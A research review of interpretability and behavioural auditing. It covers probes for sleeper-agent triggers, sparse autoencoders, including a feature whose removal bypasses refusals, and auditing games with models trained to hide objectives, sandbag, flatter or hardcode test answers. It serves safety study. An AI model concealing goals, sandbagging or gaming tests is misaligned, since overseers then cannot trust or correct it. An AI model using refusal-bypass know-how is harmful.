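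The team built a simple probe by running the model on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The difference gave a direction in the space of activations. For any new prompt, the probe measured how far the model's activations lay along that direction before the model began its reply.

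The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC above 0.99, although it was built without using the trigger or any insecure code. The same method showed no such difference in a version of the model without the trigger, so the probe was not just responding to the year.

Other controls suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The trigger must have changed the activations so much that many different directions could detect it, so the probe's success is not good evidence that it measured anything like an intention to do harm. The researchers warn that this large change may be an artefact of how the models were made, and that a model which became deceptive without deliberate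 training might not show it.

The probe also needs the model's activations on the prompt being checked. It can detect that a prompt is about to produce bad behaviour, which would be useful for monitoring a model in use. But it does not identify the trigger, so it would not help a tester whose prompts never contain it.

### Checking whether a model used its usual method

The bracket heads, the shapes of the clouds and the probe are all signs of how a network will behave on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from mechanisms that researchers had already identified. They reasoned that if a model solves familiar examples by a certain method, it will probably be right on a new example when it uses that method, and less reliable when it does not.

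One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". In the known mechanism, part of the model's activations represents whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers located this part in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, by copying activations from one prompt into another and checking that the output changed as expected under this mechanism.

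The researchers then used the part of the model's internals that represents "first" or "second" to judge its answers to unfamiliar prompts, such as ones with names from another language. Suppose the model answers such a prompt with the first name. The researchers copy that part into the model's processing of a familiar prompt, such as "Carl and Dora went to the shop, and Carl gave a book to". The normal answer there is "Dora", but if the copied part represents "first", the model should now answer "Carl". They repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more often the model gives the expected name, the more likely they judge its original answer to be right.

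The table compares this method, called counterfactual simulation, with two others. One measures confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The other trains a probe on activations at the end of the prompt, which researchers often choose without knowing what role they play. Each figure is the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the changed prompts.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
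|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name; names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Deciding whether a price is in a range; different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts; different worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Following an instruction; greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes to five tasks. Many internal features predicted correct answers on familiar prompts, but few still did on the changed ones. Those few were mostly features that affected the model's answer.

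This result is compatible with the bracket experiment, where heads predicted a rule that they did not help to apply, because the two studies compare different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks, and a side effect of learning a rule can reveal which networks learned it. Huang and colleagues studied one model on many inputs, and a feature that the model doesn't use is unlikely to change when an answer goes wrong. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

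The method requires someone to already know at least part of the mechanism. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the researchers could use only the multiple-choice format that the questions share, and on ordinary questions their methods predicted no better than the model's own confidence did. Like Anthropic's probe, the method also has to run the model on each new input, so the tester still needs the inputs, though not the right answers to them.

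### An input that a mechanism suggested

Researchers who understand a mechanism well enough should be able to think of an input that will make it fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

One study examined how a language model decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. Suppose each line can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would bring the total to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. People can see at a glance how much room is left, but a language model receives only a list of tokens of different lengths, so it has to keep count of the characters.

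Gurnee and colleagues found activations that represent the number of characters so far on a line and others that represent the line's width. Some attention heads compare the two to estimate how much room is left, and the model combines that estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. To test this account, they replaced the model's representation of the current count with the average representation for a different count. The model then changed its prediction about whether to start a new line, as it should if it uses that representation.

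Next, they examined the same heads on a wider range of texts. From the end of one line, the heads normally attend to the end of the previous line, which marks where counting should start. But in records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to "@@", a symbol that separates sections of those records. This suggested that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the sentence about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the heads gave it part of their attention and the model no longer predicted the new line properly. The symbol also led the model to make mistakes when they asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

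The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would do the same. Most had only a moderate effect, and a new line usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these also occur in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the network's prediction of a new line more, which supports the researchers' explanation as well as their prediction.

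Someone testing only inputs and outputs could have found the problem by trying the same 180 pairs of characters, but would have needed a reason to insert such pairs. Reading more of the model's outputs on code would probably not have provided one, because attending to "@@" may well be correct in code. The reason came from seeing that the same heads do slightly different jobs in prose and code.

To make this prediction, though, the researchers had to run the model on text other than ordinary prose and see the heads behave differently, so they still needed a wide enough range of inputs. If none of their texts had contained "@@", their account of line breaking would have been just as accurate for ordinary prose but would not have revealed the problem.

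This is the clearest of these examples of predicting behaviour from an understood mechanism, and it took a detailed study of one small skill. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that the model does well and that depends on quantities that can be defined exactly, such as the number of characters in a line. They say their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to define. Many of the properties developers most want to predict, such as whether a model will be honest in an unfamiliar situation, are hard to define exactly.

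## How findings about internals also fail on new inputs

Gurnee and colleagues discovered the effect of "@@" only because some of their texts contained it. Researchers usually establish findings about a network's internals by running the network on a set of inputs, so these findings, like test scores, may not hold for other inputs.

### Where a dataset enters

Tools for reading a network's activations depend on the inputs used to build them. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may rely on anything that happens to accompany the label in those examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Its training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features. An SAE might have 32,768 features, with about 60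 active at a time. Because the number of features is limited, they tend to represent whatever is common in the training text.

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, and the name may not fit other passages. *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature of Google's Gemma 2 that was associated with refusals in English (p = 0.014) but with compliance in Japanese. The English result is weak because the feature was one of more than 14,000, and about 200 of those would have a p-value that low by chance alone. The feature may not have represented refusal in either language.

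Ablation depends on data too, because researchers have to replace the activations they disable with other values. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small language model choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons (individual units in the network) to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions had almost no effect either. Their values were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them apparently removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on, not information about a particular city.

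In a second experiment, the questions required two facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in and what that country's capital is. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the first fact. In 26 of 32 cases across three models, the model then began its answer with that fact, such as "France". The same neurons had a similar effect when the question was reworded, but a much weaker one on questions about other facts. Effects also varied between inputs in Li and colleagues' bracket networks, where flattening a head's attention could do little on familiar strings and a lot on new ones.

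### A refusal feature that depended on the training text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same small chat model, with the same settings and amount of text. They trained one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations.

They then looked for a known feature of such models, a direction in their activations that controls refusal. Earlier work had found this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests.

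A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the direction better than 32 features from the web SAE combined. The chat SAE's most important feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Disabling it bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the direction. The web SAE's most important feature was often active at the end of the model's own replies and had no obvious connection to refusal.

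A researcher with only the web SAE might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of refusal. The usual measure of quality would have done little to reveal the mistake, because on chat text the web SAE accounted for 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat SAE.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat text captured the refusal direction better than the web SAE did, even though it used the version of the model from before chat training. These results come from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of text and model, and Kissane and colleagues call them preliminary. They recommend training SAEs on text from the relevant domain, which helps only if someone already knows what that domain is.

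### Sparse features and plain probes on disguised requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help on new inputs. They tried to detect whether a user's request was harmful from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a larger chat model. The 4,046 training prompts included some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The shifted test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. It also had prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous instruction.

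The researchers expected the SAEs to do better than a plain linear probe on the new prompts. A plain probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to use accidental patterns.

The plain probe generalized better than the SAE features. It reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features fit them and did well on held-out familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

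Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAEs. The researchers trained plain probes on activations reconstructed by an SAE and compared them with probes on the original activations. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was for the probes trained on reconstructions.

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
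| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss on new prompts was 16 to 27 times as large as on held-out familiar ones. Someone who checked only familiar prompts would have thought the SAEs preserved almost everything relevant to the task.

The plain probe also uses the network's internals, and it worked almost perfectly on the new prompts, so this is not a failure of internal methods in general. The SAEs may also have helped the plain probe. While preparing the data, the team noticed an SAE feature for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which the probe might otherwise have relied on. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. They also found no way of adding SAEs to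 other methods that consistently improved results.

Smith and colleagues do not treat one task as decisive, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test. But they knew of few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods, and they gave SAE research a lower priority.

Later work supports their doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a more promising use, in which directions found by SAEs help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Researchers could use this to recognize when an earlier finding may not apply, though not to predict what the network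 will do instead.

### Simplified copies that stop matching the original

Researchers often try to understand a network by replacing part of it with something simpler. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplified copies still match the original on new inputs.

Researchers trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the right type, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position. The researchers compressed these lists by keeping only the directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training strings.

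With four directions left, the copy made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the copy often differed from it. The compressed lists seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That can be enough for strings that never go deeper than two, where "odd" can only mean depth 1, but too little for deeper strings, where "odd" could also mean depth 3.

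Another simplified copy erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of a head's attention to the position with the highest score, and it matched the original on every kind of test except strings nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the copy did slightly better, so predictions based on the copy would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

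The researchers also trained larger networks on Java code and made copies with one attention head simplified at a time. The copies matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java. For one head that helped to repeat earlier words, the match on such words fell from 75% in Java to as low as 61% in other languages. The match was not clearly worse on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues that help to predict brackets. All these networks were small, so the size of the gap in current language models is unknown.

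Friedman and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, which alone could not have revealed what some retinal cells do, because those cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many different explanations of the same network can pass every check, which makes any one of them harder to trust. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

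The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that got every answer right. They then found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also started with an algorithm and searched for places where the network might carry it out. To check a match, they changed the network's activations and compared the effect with that of the equivalent change in the algorithm. Two different algorithms had matches that passed this check perfectly, 159 in total.

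As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is for someone who only wants to predict outputs. This task has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, and every explanation gives the right output for all four. Having several explanations causes wrong predictions only when they agree on the inputs used to check them and disagree on others. Having several explanations is also a problem for anyone who wants to edit the network and needs to know which part to change.

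Evidence from real language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five models for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in the text. When they changed only how common the words were, the search returned different circuits. But connections found with one set of words also worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The circuits appeared to be different descriptions of one computation.

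Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. The paper studied how GPT-2 small, an old language model, completes a sentence with the right name, a task Huang and colleagues also used. Mahale varied the settings of the analysis, using only options from published software, and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

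Some of this disagreement came from differences in the circuits' size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contained some information, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same conclusion. The circuits also behaved differently, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale's findings may differ from those of Makou and colleagues because Mahale mostly changed the method, while Makou and colleagues kept the method and changed the inputs.

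### The doctor neuron

Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation model to show how data can leave a neuron's meaning unclear. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" does not specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires a choice, and the model writes the masculine "El doctor". In the example, researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form and want to know whether the model chose it because the person is a doctor.

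Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and the neuron is active for all of them and for nobody else. It could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't show which. Ablating the neuron on those examples doesn't help either, because that would remove the masculine form whichever concept the neuron represents.

The neuron might respond to only the first property, only the second, either one, or only both together. Testing it on sentences that have one property without the other can show which.

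| What the neuron represents | Male doctor (familiar) | Female doctor (new) | Male nurse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Male | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Either one | Active | Active | Active |
| Both together | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The four rows match on the familiar case, but each has a different pattern on the two new ones. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession. If it represents "male", this neuron is not evidence of bias, although an earlier part of the network could have inferred "male" from "doctor".

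Lee and colleagues use such cases to derive three standards for claims about a network's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the training data. It should also be predictive, meaning it leads to testable expectations about what the model will do. They rate four families of methods against these standards.

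| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Networks built to use concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three criteria, but the ratings seem to describe how people usually use these methods more than what the methods allow. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make a falsifiable prediction about new bracket strings, and it was often right.

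### Whether chosen inputs answer the objection

A claim about a network's internals can be useful before anyone knows that it is right, because researchers can test it on inputs chosen to prove it wrong. In the translation example, two well-chosen sentences test the claim better than any number of familiar ones. Such tests also make it less important that several explanations fit the original data. If the explanations make different predictions, researchers can look for an input on which they disagree. Someone who only wants to predict the network's behaviour can use any of them if their predictions are always the same.

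Partial evidence about a network's weights can also rule out some behaviors on every possible input. In the network that outputs w1x1 + w2x2 with weights (1, 0), knowing only that w2 is zero is enough to exclude every rule that depends on x2. This conclusion comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on which inputs were tested. In a large network, though, information can usually reach the output by many routes, so a single zero weight excludes very little.

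These points answer much of the objection, but only for explanations that someone has thought of. A neuron that responded to any mention of a hospital might give the same results as one that represents "doctor", if the female doctor in the test sentence works in a hospital and the male nurse works in a school. Researchers would need to suspect this before they could test it. A network may also have a mechanism that stays inactive on every input they try, such as one that only a rare trigger activates.

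As with "@@", a tester could have found the translation model's bias from its outputs alone, but would have needed a reason to try sentences about female doctors.

### Proofs that cover a range of inputs

Researchers could avoid relying on samples by proving that an explanation holds for every input in some range. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image networks. They join a circuit and the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input. They then use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a region around chosen images. Circuits found this way had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by ordinary searches, and the latter could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to an image.

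Such a region is very small compared with all possible images. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a proof covers changes of up to 0.01 up or down in every pixel. The region's share of all possible images is then 0.02 to the power 784, which is 1 divided by a number with more than 1,300 digits. This fraction exaggerates how little the proof covers, since almost all the other images are meaningless noise. But a road in snow differs from the same road in daylight by far more than 0.01 per pixel, so a proof about the daylight scene would not cover the snowy one.

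The proof also shows only that the circuit matches the network in that region. People still have to work out what the circuit does, and they could misread it just as they could misread the doctor neuron.

A proof can cover all inputs when there are very few, as with the four inputs to "exclusive or". Hadad and colleagues worked with standard image networks from verification research, which are tiny compared with current language models. No such proof is available for a current language model over the range of requests its users send. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

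## Combining behavioural tests with internal evidence

Conclusions drawn from behavioural tests and from a network's internals can both be wrong for new inputs. Researchers disagree about what to use each kind of evidence for, and some doubt that internal evidence is necessary.

### Whether running the model is enough

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that people can judge whether to trust an AI system by running it on inputs of their choice, and that understanding its internals is neither necessary nor sufficient. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their own pulse after receiving a pacemaker, but gradually learn to trust the device.

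Shen defines a contract, which specifies a range of inputs, the properties of behaviour that matter on them, and a standard for success. A system is more trustworthy when the evidence makes success more likely. A user who can sample inputs from the specified range can estimate the system's performance directly. Other users have to infer it from evidence such as tests on different inputs, or proofs about what a particular design can do.

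This position is hard to dismiss, because users care about a network's internals mainly for what they imply about its behaviour. Shen also points out that explanations can be untrustworthy, so a user who relies on one must judge both the explanation and the model. A weak model that people can understand may deserve less trust than a stronger model that people can't understand.

However, the user may also need to know something about the network's design. For example, a tester who knows that a network has the form w1x1 + w2x2 can run it on (1, 0) and (0, 1) to find both weights, then work out its output on every other input. A tester who doesn't know the form could run it a million times and still not be sure of its output on the next input. Shen's framework allows proofs that link a model's design to its behaviour. Shen also grants that interpretability can reduce how much data a user needs,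 and can help when the contract is underspecified. The contract for a general-purpose chatbot is usually very underspecified.

### Better tests of behaviour

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the trouble with testing comes from recording too little. Suppose two negotiators get the same discount for a client, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats. They would get the same score if it were based only on the discount, but anyone who watched the negotiations would see the difference.

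Testers can also try to infer an AI agent's strategy from its long record of actions, then change one feature of its surroundings and see whether it acts differently. Cherep and colleagues describe a very simple robot controller that ignored the robot's sensors but did about as well on the usual benchmarks as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Without examining any network's activations, researchers found that adding noise to the sensors made the trained controllers much worse, while the simple one kept working.

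The UK AI Security Institute ran another test of this kind in its replays of the Mythos 5 attack. It varied what the model knew and compared the model's answers with its actions.

Cherep and colleagues describe their programme as complementary to interpretability. They conclude from the history of psychology that studying only inputs and outputs limits how well anyone can understand behaviour, and that failing to detect an ability does not show that it is absent.

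### Showing that an ability is absent

Barez and colleagues go further and argue that some questions require mechanistic evidence. Their examples include finding hidden aims that don't show in a model's outputs, giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs, and verifying that a model lacks a capability. They say behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

The argument is strongest for a model that might hide what it can do, like the one that calls both ravens and crows "crow". Evidence that distinguishes it from a weaker model has to come from something other than its answers, such as its activations, weights or training records.

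But the necessary internal evidence may not be available. Barez and colleagues also warn that an analysis may find one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. Such gaps matter more when a researcher claims that a model lacks an ability than when they claim it has one. A researcher can show that a model can recall how to make a poison by finding one route by which it does so, but showing that it can't requires excluding every route. In addition, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, while an agent's behaviour may involve thousands.

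All three papers allow for both kinds of evidence, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Behavioural tests are enough when a user can sample the inputs that matter and score the outputs. The papers disagree about claims that cover inputs nobody can sample, such as "this model will never help with a cyberattack". Shen would define the claim more precisely and collect more behavioural evidence, while Barez and colleagues would look for the mechanism. Which approach is better depends partly on whether internal methods work well enough, which auditing experiments can measure.

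### The test-and-inspect loop

Behavioural tests and internal evidence can complement each other. When a test gives an odd result, researchers can examine the network's internals and propose a rule that would explain it. They then use the rule to choose a new input, preferably one for which a rival explanation predicts a different output, and run the network to see which prediction is right. If the rule's prediction is wrong, they have another odd result to explain.

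The loop can also start with internal evidence, as it did with the "@@" symbol. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind. The researchers had trained a language model to be sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and to avoid admitting this. Another model, the investigator, had to find out what was unusual about the first.

With only an ordinary chat interface, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. When the researchers also gave it readings from a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in 8 of 16. The readings showed active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. They did not establish a bias, since a model that discussed regulation fairly could have the same features active, but they gave the investigator a reason to ask about AI policy. It kept asking until the answers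 revealed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.

The internal readings were useful but not essential. Two of the tools that used only prompts and replies each led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs.

Anthropic used internal evidence when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool it used, which consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction accurate.

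The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the activation, and a description can meet that standard without being true. The researchers therefore treated the descriptions as leads to check. In the audit, the tool helped diagnose several safety problems and found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

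### Auditing games

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks's group trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective, then to conceal that objective when questioned. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

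So people can find a concealed objective, at least when they know it exists. But four teams are too few to compare methods reliably, and each team can take part only once because it then knows the answer. In a later exercise, Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging in some models, so that they deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Teams with only black-box access could not reliably identify these models. Barez and colleagues expect behavioural tests to fail in this kind of case.

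Automated investigators can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. AuditBench has 56 target models, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Between them, the models have 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour. The tougher method, called KTO, penalised replies that disclosed it as well as rewarding replies that did not.

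The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results across all the targets.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
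| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but white-box tools helped with some targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the KTO training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

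Trying to make models more honest did harm because they often confessed to problems they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. Other internal evidence was accurate, but the investigator did not use it. For example, one target wrote programs that passed their tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

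### Why the ranking is uncertain

These results are evidence that an audit can fail even with access to activations, and weaker evidence that black-box methods are better in general.

The best black-box tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, which most of the internal tools lacked. Without the helper, these black-box tools were no better than ordinary chat. The sparse autoencoder and two other internal tools read activations only from 50 general prompts. Part of the difference in performance between the two groups may therefore come from the range of inputs, and an internal tool might do better with the same helper.

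This explanation fits a behaviour called contextual optimism, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped to find it. If none of the general prompts mentioned Anthropic, the activations they produced may have contained little trace of the behaviour. When the investigator had the model write messages as if it were the user, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

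The investigator's skill matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as investigators become more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different benchmark, with a deliberately misaligned model, and found that investigators who could read activations as text did better than those with the baseline tools.

The planted models are another source of uncertainty. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how well an internal tool can find it. The researchers compared two small models that both showed the same planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One had lost much of its general ability and repeated itself in ordinary chat. They examined both with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words it would produce from them. Words related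 to the planted behaviour appeared more often in the model that had kept more of its general ability.

Across 19 such models, the rank correlation between the logit lens's success and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.76. Wang and colleagues also took 80 models released by other researchers and used a gentler method to retrain each to follow the same hidden rule. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an internal tool can look worse than it is when tested on damaged models.

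Testing internal tools on models with deliberately planted behaviours can also make the tools seem more effective than they are, as may have happened with Anthropic's probes for trained-in triggers. Narrow training sometimes leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

### What a failed audit implies

The AuditBench results also give an idea of how strongly a failed search suggests that a behaviour is absent. Continuing plain text with the helper model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On the models trained on conversations and given the KTO training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

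Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and searches for it with a method that never reports a behaviour that isn't there. If the method finds real hidden behaviours 86.6% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 12% (0.134 / (0.134 + 1)). If it finds them only 22.2% of the time, the probability is still 44%. With a real model, the tester doesn't know which rate applies.

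The assumption about false reports is also generous, because the investigator always makes ten guesses. The benchmark can check these against the right answer, but a real auditor would have to test each one on new inputs. Finding a hidden behaviour therefore depends on this last step of the loop as well as on the tool that suggested the guess.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the team says it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

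Anthropic made this change partly because a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers also need to investigate misconduct after it happens, which often requires finding out what influenced a decision that the model did not explain.

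Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and that Anthropic is beginning to base monitors for deployed models on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Other monitors use probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking and can raise an alarm while an agent is still working.

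A monitor reads the activations for the actual input, so nobody has to anticipate that input. It may still miss misconduct unlike the examples used to build it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

### What outside evaluators can inspect

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can find odd behaviour and test a prediction about it, but the step in between, reading or changing activations, requires access to the model's internals. Outsiders can do this work on open models such as Llama, but what they find may not hold for a company's unreleased model. They could also ask the company to run the analysis, but they would have to trust its tools and its choice of what to report.

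Even the best black-box tools in AuditBench require the investigator to be able to choose the first words of the model's reply, or to send text without the formatting that marks who is speaking, which a chat window doesn't allow.

Two developers recently gave outside evaluators more access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

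On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, depending on what they need. These include training data, source code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

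| Assessor | Task | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts |
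| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform |

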